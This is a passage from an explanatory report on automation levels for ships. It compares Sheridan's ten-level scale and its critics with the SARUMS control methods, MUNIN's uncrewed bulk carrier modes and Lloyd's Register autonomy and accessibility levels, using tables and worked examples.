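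Profiles resolve much of this complaint because they allow any combination. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that using profiles means giving up the general rules a single scale was meant to provide, such as "above this level, operators lose track of the situation". If every system has its own profile, researchers may end up describing each one as a unique case. With *Alder* and *Birch*, for example, the profile shows that the two officers know different things, but the comparison between them came from working through the encounter.

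A deeper complaint is that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote John Lee, another contributor to the 2018 issue, who argues that handing functions to a machine creates new functions for the people left to manage it. They apply this to the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety regulator has adopted. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over immediately when necessary. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to one member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, has to finish the assignment without notice if the other member gets stuck, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

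When software proposes a turn in the crossing, the human no longer has to think of one, but now has to judge the proposal, notice when the software has missed a vessel, and decide when to switch it off. The table of four stages has no row for these added jobs. Splitting the task into stages may even make the omission worse, because it creates more handovers. At Bureau Veritas's A2, the system hands over to the human for the decision, and the human hands back to the system for the action. Each handover requires that the next party has what it needs, but the entries "System, System, Human, System" show only who performs each stage, not whether this requirement is met.

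Critics also say that levels don't help designers. Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear power stations. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member should handle these exchanges or the whole crew should hear them. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. They doubt that levels predict how professionals perform, as opposed to students in laboratories, and suspect that the concept itself is at fault. They wrote that the field might still be in its infancy after 65 years.

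### The replies

Sheridan answered, as already mentioned, that the levels were never a prescription for design. He did not defend every later use of them, and Canellas and Haga quote him as naming the American car categories as a key example of levels that don't suit their context. His answer is a fair defence of the 1978 list, but it does little to help anyone who puts a level into a contract or regulation, because those documents do prescribe something.

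Levels can also be useful for finding gaps in a scheme. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) examined level 3 of the SAE scheme for cars, in which the car drives and asks the human to take over when necessary. They worked out how best to design that request and concluded that a car designed this way no longer fits the definition of level 3. The scheme was therefore missing at least one important level. A list of who may act, and on what condition, suits this kind of checking well.

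Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, defended levels as one part of a larger model. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) presents her reply as a case for keeping levels while covering a broader range of design factors, such as the interface. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, place the level alongside the choices of what to automate and when. The larger model starts from a problem that *From Here to Autonomy* calls the automation conundrum. As more automation is added to a system and becomes more reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. A designer can respond by lowering the level, improving the display, or changing the level as circumstances change.

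Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. He merges stages and levels into an overall measure, so that a system counts as more automated if it has higher levels or if its automation reaches later stages. This restores a single quantity for comparing systems, which researchers need to look for trends. It would also bring back the problem of *Alder* and *Birch* in a new form, because very different profiles can have similar totals.

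The complaint about the ladder is valid against a single number for a whole ship, but not against a profile for one function. The complaint about design is right, and Sheridan largely conceded it, though categories that don't help people build ships can still help sort them. Experiments have to settle whether levels predict how well people perform. None of the replies answers the complaint that work does not divide cleanly. Endsley allows for it in a larger model by adding other factors, which amounts to agreeing that the level alone leaves them out.

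### Designing from interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed starting from how people and machines depend on each other. Their method, co-active design, uses a procedure called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the task into small parts and asks, for each part, whether each party could do it reliably alone, alone but with some failures, only with help, or not at all. The designer then asks what help every other party could give, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. The designer uses the answers to work out what each party must be able to see of the other's work, what it must be able to anticipate, and how it can influence the other.

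Here is how a short analysis of *Birch* might look. The entries are illustrative.

| Part of the crossing | System's ability | What the officer or lookout can add | What the bridge then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect small boats | Good, with some misses | Sightings of boats that the sensors missed | A quick way to enter a sighting, and a view of the contacts that the filter removed |
| Establish risk of collision | Good if no contact is missing | Suspicion when a ship behaves oddly | The bearings over time, not just the verdict |
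| Choose a turn | Good within its programming | Consent, which is essential | The vessels and limits that the software took into account, and the time left to answer |
| Make the turn | Reliable | A change of mind | The intended heading, and a control that stops the turn at once |

The last column lists things to build. If the shipyard built all of them, *Birch*'s officer could judge the proposal much better, and a lookout's sighting of the fishing boat would reach the software. But the decision would still be at level 5, and the profile would hardly change, apart from a somewhat lower setting for acquisition.

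Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, made a related point about flexibility, which Kaber summarises as follows. A level describes who does what, but a designer also needs to know who *can* do what. If *Birch*'s cameras ice over, it matters whether the officer can take over the lookout using equipment already on the bridge, but the ship's normal profile has no place to record this.

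Kaber considers the two approaches most useful in different phases of a project. He would use levels at the beginning, to find feasible ways of dividing the work, and co-active design later, in detailed design and prototype tests. This suits shipping, where an owner has to specify a ship before anybody has designed the bridge. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about levels, but they warn against replacing them with another single idea, such as teamwork, because it could narrow a designer's options just as much.

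Interdependence analysis also takes more effort and knowledge than choosing a number. Its table has many rows even for one function, so it would not fit on a certificate, and two shipyards might divide the same task differently. The analysis also requires data on what each party can do. For a new collision-avoidance system, the builder may not yet know how often the sensors miss a wooden boat.

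## How did SARUMS and MUNIN adapt the levels to uncrewed vessels?

SARUMS (Safety and Regulations for European Unmanned Maritime Systems) was a working group of European governments and defence companies. In contrast to interdependence analysis, it condensed the 1978 list into five categories. The group began in 2011 under the European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on defence, and seven countries took part from the start. Hardly any rules existed for uncrewed craft at the time. In a flyer, the European Defence Agency (2012) described the project's aim as a safety framework of best practice for European navies.

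The group's main product is the European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022). Navies can choose whether to adopt it. It covers mostly fairly small surface and underwater vehicles and excludes torpedoes. In the guide, a vehicle is unmanned if nobody on board controls its navigation, even if people on board operate its mission equipment. Under the ISO vocabulary, a vehicle with people on board would not be unmanned.

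### Five methods of control

The guide calls its categories "methods of control" and numbers them from 1 to 5, with ordinary control by people on board as method 0. The controller is the person in charge of the vehicle from elsewhere. The guide explains each method with the same example, a change of course.

Under *operated* control (method 1), the controller orders a turn and the vehicle makes it. The vehicle may send back sensor data but has "no reasoning capacity in itself". Under *directed* control (method 2), the vehicle can suggest an action, such as "I would like to turn to new course". It turns if the controller answers "go" and carries on as before if the controller answers "no go" or doesn't answer.

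Under *delegated* control (method 3), the message changes to "I will turn to new course", and the vehicle turns unless the controller objects within a set time. Under *monitored* control (method 4), the vehicle reports the turn after making it. Under *autonomous* control (method 5), it turns without sending a message.

The guide describes who senses, analyses, decides and acts under each method, though not always in those words. The table's last column gives the nearest entries on the ten-level scale, in the 1978 wording.

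| SARUMS method | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manned on board | People on board | People on board | People on board | People on board | No fixed level |
| 1, operated | Controller, through the vehicle's sensors | Controller | Controller | Vehicle, on direct orders | 1 |
| 2, directed | Vehicle | Vehicle and controller | Controller | Vehicle, if ordered or permitted | 2–5 |
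| 3, delegated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle, unless the controller objects in time | Vehicle | 6 |
| 4, monitored | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle, which then reports | 7 |
| 5, autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle, without a report | 8–10, roughly |

The guide credits Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report as the basis for its diagram of the methods, which explains the resemblance to the ten levels. Both documents also concern vehicles that people control from a distance over slow or unreliable links.

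Directed control (method 2) covers four of the ten levels. It includes vehicles that offer several courses, recommend one, or wait for permission to take one. The guide's grouping loses some detail, but the differences are probably minor for a navy because the vehicle never turns without a person's consent.

The top of the scale fits less well. At level 9, the computer reports an action if it decides that the human should know, whereas a monitored vehicle (method 4) always reports and an autonomous one (method 5) never does. A vehicle that reports only unusual turns, and not routine ones, falls between the two methods. The gap is awkward because reporting by exception is an obvious way to avoid sending one person too many messages.

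Going from method 0 to method 1 moves the person off the vessel, but that person still makes all the decisions. Each later step changes what the vehicle may do or must report, so method 0 doesn't belong to the same series. *Alder* and *Birch*, the two cargo ships whose software proposes a turn and waits for an officer to accept it, would both be at method 0 because people on board are in control. If the officer did the same job from an office ashore, either ship would be at method 2.

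### Silence on the link

A controller's silence is as ambiguous here as silence on a crewed bridge, but on an uncrewed vessel the radio may also have failed. If it has, the vehicle cannot distinguish an alert controller who strongly opposes a turn from one who agrees with it.

This makes the choice between approval and veto more pressing. If the cargo ship in the crossing were uncrewed and under directed control, losing the link would leave it on a collision course, because it could not receive permission to turn. Under delegated control it would turn, but the controller could no longer stop it if the proposed turn were bad.

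Even a working link uses up part of the time for objecting. Suppose an underwater vehicle is 6 kilometres away and communicates by sound, which takes about 4 seconds to cover that distance. If the vehicle announces a turn and waits 20 seconds, the controller has

$$20 - 2 \times 4 = 12\ \text{seconds}$$

to read the message, judge the turn and answer. An objection sent after 13 seconds arrives too late. In the guide's example of delegated control, a late "no go" has the same result as silence, and the vehicle turns. The 1978 wording of level 6 asks for "plenty of time" to stop the computer, so a designer following it would have to measure that time at the controller's desk and not at the vehicle.

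Method 5, the highest on the scale, has two forms, depending on why the vehicle is silent. In *deliberate autonomy*, as the guide calls it, the silence is planned, the vehicle is equipped to manage alone, and its behaviour is predictable. In *emergent autonomy*, the silence has an unforeseen cause, and the vehicle "may be neither intended nor equipped for autonomous control". Method 5 can therefore include both the best-prepared vehicles and some of the worst-prepared.

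A second distinction is whether an autonomous vehicle may change its plan during the mission. If it follows a fixed plan that a controller prepared before launch, people ashore can predict what it is doing by running a simulation alongside it. A survey vehicle that silently follows a fixed track is at method 5, even though a person chose every leg of the route beforehand. The method number doesn't distinguish it from a vehicle that chooses its own route.

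### Authority is not ability

The guide draws an "authority divisor" between methods 2 and 3. The controller has authority over the function up to method 2, and the system has it from method 3 onward. At the divisor, the controller's role changes from approving actions to vetoing them. The American Bureau of Shipping puts its boundary between "smart" and "semi-autonomy" in the same place. Bureau Veritas uses some of the same names as SARUMS, but a human keeps the authority to decide at its "human delegated" level, whereas "delegated" in SARUMS is the first method that gives that authority to the system.

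The guide does not make clear whether responsibility crosses the line together with authority. It tells controllers that they must know who is responsible when they cross the line, and says that either the operator (here the organisation that runs the vehicle) remains responsible or the supplier of the autonomous equipment is. But the next sentence makes the controller responsible throughout the operation, whichever side of the line the vehicle is on. A navy that adopted this passage unchanged would still need its own rule for deciding who answers for a collision.

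A higher method doesn't require a more intelligent vehicle either. An appendix lists the tasks of a collision-avoidance system, including detecting objects, assessing collision risk, recognising other ships' lights and monitoring whether a manoeuvre has worked. It marks nearly all of these tasks as applicable to methods 2 to 5, so software that asks permission to turn needs much the same abilities as software that turns without asking. The guide has a separate scale, called "cognizance levels", for what a vehicle can understand from its sensors.

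This separation is useful because a navy could change a vehicle's control method without changing its hardware. For example, it could buy a vehicle with good software, run it under directed control for a year, and move it to delegated control once the controllers had seen enough of its proposals to trust them. If the proposals got worse, the navy could return it to directed control.

The vehicle's abilities still limit which methods are sensible. The guide recommends comparing the vehicle's reaction time with the time it would have to react to the fastest object it might meet. If the vehicle reacts too slowly, the planners can change the system, route the mission away from the hazard or bring a person into the loop. If nobody has tested the vehicle's ability to avoid collisions, it should stay in a part of the sea set aside for it.

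### The levels reach British industry

The five methods soon reached commercial users through Maritime UK's *An Industry Code of Practice* (2017), a voluntary code for autonomous surface ships up to 24 metres long. Maritime UK represents British shipping, ports and marine industries. Level 0 in the code is for manned vessels, and the levels of control above it use the SARUMS names in the same order, from operated to autonomous.

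The British code, published in November 2017, was presumably based on an early text of the SARUMS guide. The guide's foreword dates its first edition to May 2018, but its list of references includes a version from 2014, and its annex on collision avoidance refers readers to that version for the definitions of the five methods.

The code is now meant for a wider audience than it was at first. The first edition's title limited it to small craft, but the title of Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2022) has no length limit. The code is not a legal document, but the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)* says several manufacturers have reported that clients require compliance with it when negotiating contracts. The ninth edition is called a guide to best practice.

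A descendant of the 1978 list has thus passed through a naval guide into documents that suppliers may have to follow. This is probably harmless for a small survey boat with one controller and a few functions. For a larger ship, a contract that required "monitored control" would need to state which function and which part of the voyage it applied to, since most systems, according to the SARUMS guide, will combine several methods and change between them.

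### MUNIN's ship and the people ashore

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) was an EU-funded project that ran for three years from September 2012. It studied whether a bulk carrier could cross the deep sea with nobody on board. The ship would still have people on board near land, with a team boarding before the port approach to take control in a fairly traditional way.

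MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* describes the main systems on board, which the project built as prototypes:

- The advanced sensor module does the lookout's work. It continuously combines data from the ship's existing navigation equipment with pictures from daylight and infrared cameras.
- The autonomous navigation system follows a voyage plan prepared in advance, but has some freedom to change the route to avoid a collision or bad weather.
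- The autonomous engine monitoring and control system extends the automation already found in engine rooms.

The last of these may be harder than it sounds. An ordinary ship with an unattended engine room still has a duty engineer on call, but MUNIN's ship would have no engineer within reach for most of an ocean crossing. According to MUNIN's *Final Report* (2015) on the autonomous engine room, setting up an unmanned engine room on a cargo ship is "a tremendous challenge".

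MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *Final Report*, describe the other half of the design, a shore control centre in which each operator watches six ships. The operator has a dashboard for each ship, with 145 items of information in nine groups, each marked by a coloured flag. Green means everything is within its limits. Yellow means the operator should pay attention but may not need to act, and red means the operator must investigate and act at once. The project used simulators to test whether one person could look after six ships.

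The operator has a supervisor, who shares out the work and can call in an engineer or a captain. MacKinnon and colleagues assume that the captain is legally responsible for the ships, as on a conventional vessel. For precise steering, the captain and the operator move to a separate "situation handling room" with equipment for remote manoeuvring. MacKinnon and colleagues also imagine a chain of centres around the world handing ships over to one another, so that the centre in charge always has daylight and nobody works a night shift.

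This arrangement divides among several people the work that the SARUMS guide's examples give to one. In one of MUNIN's scenarios, a fuel injection pump fails and the operator receives a yellow alarm. The engineer analyses the fault and recommends what to do, the captain decides, and the operator carries out the decision. A table with "controller" in every column would not show the three handovers between them.

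### What makes the ship change mode

MUNIN's dashboard shows one of four modes: autonomous control, remote control from the shore centre, fail-to-safe, and manual control on board. Other project documents show that autonomous control and remote control each cover two rather different arrangements.

In normal operation, the ship runs on what MUNIN's *The Autonomous Ship* calls "fully deterministic control functions", which follow the plan and always respond the same way to the same input. If the sensors detect something unexpected, such as an object in the water or a danger of collision, an autonomous control module starts and tries to solve the problem within set constraints. If it can't, it signals a remote operator for help, and if no operator is available, it starts a fail-to-safe procedure.

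There are also two kinds of control from shore. According to MUNIN's final brochure, the operator usually gives high-level commands, for instance by updating the voyage plan or the limits within which the ship may act alone. In some situations, a team ashore takes over the steering directly.

MUNIN described these six arrangements in terms of equipment and people, so the division into four stages below is an interpretation.

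| Arrangement | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the plan | Ship | Ship | People, before the voyage | Ship | Normal conditions |
| Solving a problem within limits | Ship | Ship | Ship | Ship | An unexpected object, dangerous weather or risk of collision |
| High-level commands from shore | Ship | Ship and operator | Operator sets the plan or limits, ship works out the details | Ship | A call for help, or a change of plan ashore |
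| Direct remote control | Shore team, through the ship's sensors | Shore team | Shore team | Ship, on direct orders | A problem that needs a person to steer, or precise manoeuvring |
| Fail-to-safe | Ship | Ship | People, when they programmed the procedure | Ship | The ship needs help and no operator is available |
| Manual control on board | People on board | People on board | People on board | People on board | A team boards and confirms that it is ready |

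In the first and fifth rows, the ship only has to recognise which situation it is in and carry out what people decided earlier. This is easy to misread as the ship's own decision. In the second row, the ship makes its own choice, but only within limits that people have set.

### The crossing with nobody on board

One of MUNIN's test scenarios closely resembles the crossing. The uncrewed ship has to give way, and the other ship follows the rules. The system notifies the operator of the manoeuvre it has chosen, and the operator keeps watching until the encounter is over. The manoeuvre doesn't require the operator's permission and the scenario includes no countdown, so this is closest to level 7 on the ten-level scale. But the operator can still take remote control halfway through the turn. The ten levels describe consent before an action and reports after it, but none describes a person's ability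 to interrupt the action while it is under way.

The limits matter a good deal here. Suppose both ships make 17 knots and the uncrewed ship turns 40 degrees to starboard three minutes after detection. The two ships are closest about 12.4 minutes later. If the uncrewed ship holds its new heading until then, it will have moved sideways from its planned track by

$$17 \times \sin 40^\circ \times \frac{12.4}{60} \approx 2.3\ \text{nautical miles}.$$

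The ship can do all this alone if its limits allow it to stray 3 miles from the track. If they allow only 1 mile, the control module has to find a gentler manoeuvre, perhaps a shorter turn or a reduction in speed. If a third vessel rules these out, the module calls the shore centre. The operator can then either raise the limit to 3 miles, so that the ship makes the turn itself, or ask for the captain and have the shore team steer.

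In the first case, the human has decided how far the ship may go but not which manoeuvre it makes. This doesn't fit level 5, where the human approves a particular action, or level 7, where the human learns of the action afterwards. Rødseth, who had reviewed MacKinnon and colleagues' report for the project, later proposed the name "constrained autonomy" for operation within such limits in a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018).

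In another MUNIN scenario, the other ship doesn't follow the rules. The operator gets a red flag, assesses the situation with the supervisor and takes remote control when appropriate. The uncrewed ship therefore handles an encounter alone only if the other vessel follows the rules, which is sensible because a vessel that breaks them is much harder to predict. But the same function on the same ship can then have two different levels of autonomy within an hour, depending on how other vessels behave.

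### Categories of authority and states of a voyage

MUNIN's modes can be roughly translated into the SARUMS methods. In the give-way scenario, MUNIN's ship is under monitored control because it acts and reports. It is under operated control when the shore team steers, and it goes to method 0 when people board. The ship might move between the bottom of the SARUMS list and a place near the top several times on one voyage, so a buyer who asked for its SARUMS method would have to specify a time as well as a function.

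The SARUMS guide allows a vehicle to change control methods during a mission. In one example, the vehicle travels autonomously to its area, tracks a target semi-autonomously and returns autonomously to the pick-up point. But the methods don't include what should trigger a switch, so whoever plans the mission has to write the handover rules separately. In MUNIN, the triggers are part of the design, and a mode such as fail-to-safe, which nobody would choose for routine sailing, would make little sense without one.

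SARUMS also follows the 1978 list more closely than MUNIN does, citing it and keeping its order. When MacKinnon and colleagues introduce MUNIN's shore centre, they draw instead on Endsley's work on situation awareness and Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", the observation that automation works best when the task is easy and can add to the operator's workload when something unusual happens. Their account of the modes doesn't mention the ten levels, and the modes resemble them fairly loosely. Both include a computer that acts and then reports, but MUNIN's modes don't run in order from less automation to more.

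The difference between SARUMS and MUNIN is clearest in fail-to-safe, MUNIN's separate mode for a ship that has lost its operator. The designers have to decide beforehand what the ship will do in this mode. Under SARUMS, it would have to count as autonomous control, since the ship acts alone and may be unable to tell anybody. The SARUMS guide does define an "abort procedure", a programmed sequence that brings a vehicle to a safe state after a fault, but keeps it separate from the methods of control.

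They can't make the result completely safe, however. A bulk carrier that stops its engine may still drift towards rocks or lie in the path of another ship. Rødseth prefers the term "minimum risk condition" to "fail to safe" because no single state protects a ship against every hazard. The right response also depends on where the ship is when the link fails. Stopping might be reasonable in an empty ocean, but in the crossing the ship still has to keep out of the other vessel's way.

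## How does Lloyd's Register divide work between crew and system?

Lloyd's Register wrote its autonomy levels for ships that it would later have to inspect and certify. It announced them in July 2016 as part of ShipRight, its procedures for checking a ship's safety and reliability during design and construction. According to Marine Link's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016), the announcement sets out six levels, from AL1 to AL6, and describes AL6 as a fully autonomous ship that nobody needs to access during a mission.

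Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) defines each level. Its definitions are adapted from a draft of the ShipRight procedure, so the wording may differ slightly from the July 2016 version. The code also has a seventh level, AL0, for manual operation.

### From AL0 to AL6

At AL0, people make every decision and control every action. Rather confusingly, individual systems may still have some autonomy under the definition, with a human in or on the loop. This presumably lets a ship with an autopilot count as manual.

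At AL1, people still take every action, but a decision-support tool can present options "or otherwise influence the actions chosen". The tool uses data from systems on board. AL2 is the same, except that the data may also come from outside the ship.

The system begins to act for itself at AL3 ("active" human in the loop), where decisions and actions take place "with human supervision". At AL4 (human on the loop), the system decides and acts autonomously under supervision, and people must have an opportunity to override "high impact" decisions. AL5 and AL6 are both called "fully autonomous". The system makes and carries out all decisions at both levels, but a human rarely supervises it at AL5, and nobody supervises it during the mission at AL6.

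The definitions cover decisions, actions and sources of data but contain almost nothing about analysis, so the table involves some interpretation, especially in its third column. The last column uses the 1978 wording of the ten-level scale.

| Autonomy level | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, manual | Not specified | Human | Human | Human | 1 |
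| AL1, on-board decision support | Systems on board | Human and support tool | Human | Human | 2–4 |
| AL2, on- and off-board decision support | Systems on board or elsewhere | Human and support tool | Human | Human | 2–4 |
| AL3, human in the loop | Systems on board or elsewhere | System and human | System, with a human taking part | System | 5, probably |
| AL4, human on the loop | System | System | System, though a human can override high-impact decisions | System | 6 or 7 |
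| AL5, rarely supervised | System | System | System | System | 7–10 |
| AL6, unsupervised | System | System | System | System | 7–10 |

### What the levels merge and what they add

Lloyd's Register treats every form of advice at levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale as decision support. It also drops the differences in reporting that separate levels 7 to 9. AL5 and AL6 have no rule about reporting, so a vessel that sends a message after every turn could still be AL6, as long as nobody ashore is supervising it.

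The line between AL1 and AL2 has no counterpart in the 1978 list. Suppose software recommends a route around bad weather. It is at AL1 if it uses only the ship's own barometer and wind gauge, and at AL2 if it also uses a forecast from shore. The officer has the same choice in both cases, but at AL2 the advice may also be wrong because the link has failed or somebody has tampered with the forecast.

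This mattered to Lloyd's Register because the levels belonged to a procedure for "cyber-enabled" ships, whose systems depend on digital connections. Cyber security was one of six risk areas in the procedure, according to PortNews' *LR releases Type Approval Requirements for components within Cyber Enabled Systems* (2017). Lloyd's Register could not certify a ship's level of autonomy as safe unless the ship met the security requirements.

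AL3 is the hardest level to interpret. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, a human takes part in every decision, perhaps by pressing a button to approve it, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. But "with human supervision" could also describe a system that starts a manoeuvre while an officer watches. Suppliers could claim AL3 for either design, so a buyer who cares about the difference, as most should, would have to specify it separately in the contract.

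Under AL4, the human's right to object can depend on how much is at stake, a sensible idea that the ten-level scale lacks. The system might have to announce a large change of course in advance, but not a change in engine speed. That would put the first decision at level 6 and the second at level 7 or above, though both fall under AL4. It also spares the supervisor trivial messages. However, the code doesn't define "high impact", so the designer in effect decides which choices a human can stop.

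Sources also disagree about who is in control at AL4. Rødseth and Wennersberg read the ten-level scale as leaving the human effectively in control up to level 6, because a person who can veto an action still makes the final decision. The SARUMS guide places the limit of human authority one level lower, between approval and veto. A high-impact decision at AL4 is therefore the human's under the first reading and the system's under the second.

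AL5 and AL6 differ in how often somebody supervises the vessel, but the code gives no figure for "rarely", so a check every hour and a check every day could both qualify. AL6 may accurately describe a small submersible that is out of radio contact for most of its mission, but it is less plausible for a merchant ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that an owner needs to change the ship's instructions during a voyage, that a captain somewhere must have some control over it, and that few owners would leave such a valuable asset unsupervised. They also argue that once an operator is available, it usually costs less to leave the most complex situations to that person than to build automation for them.

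The levels do not specify where the people are, and the human need not be a member of the crew. The term "off-board" in AL2 refers to data. On an ordinary ship, AL0 means that the crew does everything. The code applies the same definition to craft that can operate with nobody on board, where AL0 would mean steering by remote control.

### What a level was for

The owner chose a level early in the 2016 procedure, which began with the owner's "business need" and ended with Lloyd's Register classing the ship's systems, meaning that it accepted them under its own rules. The builder and the equipment makers used the level to determine what to design, and Lloyd's Register used it to identify which risks to examine. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that Lloyd's Register, unlike the IMO, attached new requirements to increasing automation.

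Lloyd's Register issued a preliminary version of its code for unmanned marine systems in February 2017 and launched the code on 13 June, according to Marine Log's *LR launches code for unmanned marine systems* (2017). The code covers autonomous and remotely controlled craft on or below the surface, but not tethered underwater vehicles or operator training. It is "goal-based", meaning it states what a craft must achieve and lets the designer propose how. The designer can rely on existing rules and standards where they fit and on a risk assessment where none exist.

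The owner first writes a concept of operations, a document that describes what the craft is for, where it will work and in what weather, how it avoids collisions, and which backup modes it has. The autonomy level is one entry in this document. Its template gives "AL3, AL4, AL5 or AL6" as examples. In a separate entry, the owner states whether the craft will be remotely operated, occasionally manned, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

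The level then affects two of the code's eight technical chapters. Control and navigation systems must be reliable enough for the chosen autonomy level, and the control system must give its operator feedback that suits the level. Autonomy levels don't appear in the chapters on structure, stability, electrical power, propulsion, fire and auxiliary systems.

Some requirements apply to every autonomous control system, even at AL6. Somebody must be able to override the system within a time that suits the operation, and the craft must maintain its link with the operator as far as is reasonably practicable. Every operator's console needs an independent emergency control that puts the craft into a safe state. Under this code, an "unsupervised" craft therefore has nobody watching it, but somebody must still be able to interrupt it. The code doesn't define a safe state in general, so each owner must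 work out what is safe for their craft and the waters it operates in.

A craft may also combine several levels. The code allows a system at a high level to fall back on one at a lower level when something goes wrong, so an AL5 craft might revert to remote control at AL0. The owner of such a craft needs a person ready to steer it, even if that person rarely has to.

### What an owner had to prove

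The code bases the amount of testing on a second grade, the level of integrity, rather than on the autonomy level. The level of integrity depends on what would happen if a system failed. The owner considers the effects on people on board, people and objects nearby, the environment, and the craft's own ability to work and survive. A system needs high integrity if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, medium if they would be acceptable only with some mitigation, and low otherwise.

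The code's draft requirements then scale the checks:

| What is checked | High integrity | Medium integrity | Low integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lloyd's Register appraises the plans | Lloyd's Register reviews the plans | Designer states that the design complies |
| Major components | Independent inspector certifies them | Independent quality department or third party certifies them | Manufacturer certifies them |
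| Trials | Tests against specified performance criteria | Tests under normal working conditions | Tests under normal working conditions |
| Later modifications | Lloyd's Register approves them | Lloyd's Register reviews them | Owner records them for review |

A more autonomous craft doesn't necessarily have more severe failures. A steering failure on a large tanker under constant human supervision may do far more damage than one on an unsupervised survey boat the size of a canoe. Lloyd's Register was right to grade autonomy and severity separately, though this means that a high AL is not evidence of strict testing.

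At the start of the project, the owner submits a plan for showing that the craft meets each requirement. The evidence includes construction drawings, design calculations, certificates for software and components, results of software tests and cyber-security audits, and a plan for maintenance and later surveys. Surveyors may also inspect the craft during construction and watch its trials. If the craft meets the requirements, the owner receives a certificate, which stays valid only while the craft continues to comply.

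*Safety of Autonomous Shipping* (James, Chaplow and Palmer, 2022) describes five years of applying the code. The three Lloyd's Register specialists were surprised by how many projects had no clear concept of operations. Writing one often reduced the work, because it showed which failures mattered. For instance, a small, slow craft under supervision may not need highly reliable propulsion and steering, since it can hardly become a hazard and its operators can recover it quickly.

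Software caused more trouble than hulls or engines. Much of it had grown out of laboratory experiments and been patched as problems appeared. Developers may have tested it only in good weather with sensors in good condition. Some algorithms for following the collision regulations had no proper input from skilled navigators. James and colleagues also often found that builders had duplicated both hardware and software, which protects against a broken circuit but not against a fault that both copies share.

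A rough calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose a control computer fails on one voyage in 1,000, so that two independent computers would both fail on one voyage in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a programming error present in both machines. The chance of losing both is then about

$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.0001,$$

or one voyage in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. The figures are invented, but they show why the specialists look for backups that work in different ways.

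James and colleagues wrote that builders could not use machine learning in safety-critical systems at the time because Lloyd's Register had no formal process for verifying it. This restriction is easy to overlook because a camera that recognises other vessels may use machine learning even if the main control system does not.

Most of the craft certified by 2022 were under remote control or close supervision, and the specialists' experience was with systems under 24 metres long. Many builders could fit an independent emergency stop or a separate way to control the motors instead of proving that the autonomy itself was reliable. So although the template offers AL3 to AL6 as examples, much of the code's early use was probably at AL3 or below. Larger ships were further behind, and Lloyd's Register's *AI and autonomy* (2023) describes their lack of autonomy assured by a classification society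 as a significant barrier.

### The same letters, a different scale

In December 2017, Lloyd's Register revised the ShipRight procedure and replaced its autonomy levels. According to Maritime London's *Revised update of Lloyd's Register's Cyber-enabled ships ShipRight procedure launched* (2017), the new levels are called "Accessibility Levels for Autonomy/Remote Access", still abbreviated AL. They are numbered from 1 to 5, although the announcement also describes an AL0.

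An accessibility level describes how much access a digital connection or an autonomous controller has to one of the ship's systems, and what control people on board have over that access. The announcement does not describe AL3 or AL4, so their entries in the last column are inferences from its description of AL5. That description suggests that the upper levels depend on whether someone on board must give permission and whether someone on board can override the system.

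| Label | Autonomy level | Accessibility level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Manual | Information only, with no access |
| AL1 | Decision support from data on board | Manual access |
| AL2 | Decision support from data on or off the ship | Digital access for remote or autonomous monitoring |
| AL3 | Human in the loop | Presumably control with permission from on board |
| AL4 | Human on the loop | Presumably control without permission, but with an override on board |
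| AL5 | Rarely supervised | Autonomous monitoring and control, with no permission needed and no override possible on board |
| AL6 | Unsupervised | No such level |

A harbour tug that a captain ashore steers with a joystick has autonomy level AL0, the lowest, because a human makes every decision and controls every action. Its accessibility level must be higher than AL2, because commands from outside the ship move the rudder. If nobody on board had to permit those commands or could override them, the steering would presumably be at accessibility level AL5, the highest.

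The new scale suits a surveyor who wants to know what a fault or an intruder could do through a connection. Lloyd's Register assigned an accessibility level to each system separately and scaled the risk assessment to match, so an engine that only sent readings ashore needed less scrutiny than one that accepted commands. But the scale no longer shows clearly who makes the decisions. In the announcement, AL2 covers both remote and autonomous monitoring, so an owner has to ask whether a person or a program is interpreting the readings.

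The revision also made the level part of a "descriptive note", an entry that records a feature of a classed ship. At the same time, Lloyd's Register introduced notes for digital maintenance, performance optimisation and cyber security. A ship could therefore earn recognition for a connected engine without being labelled autonomous as a whole.

### What Lloyd's Register uses in 2026

The accessibility levels replaced the autonomy levels in the ShipRight procedure, but the code for unmanned systems had already been published with the older scale. The two documents have developed separately since then.

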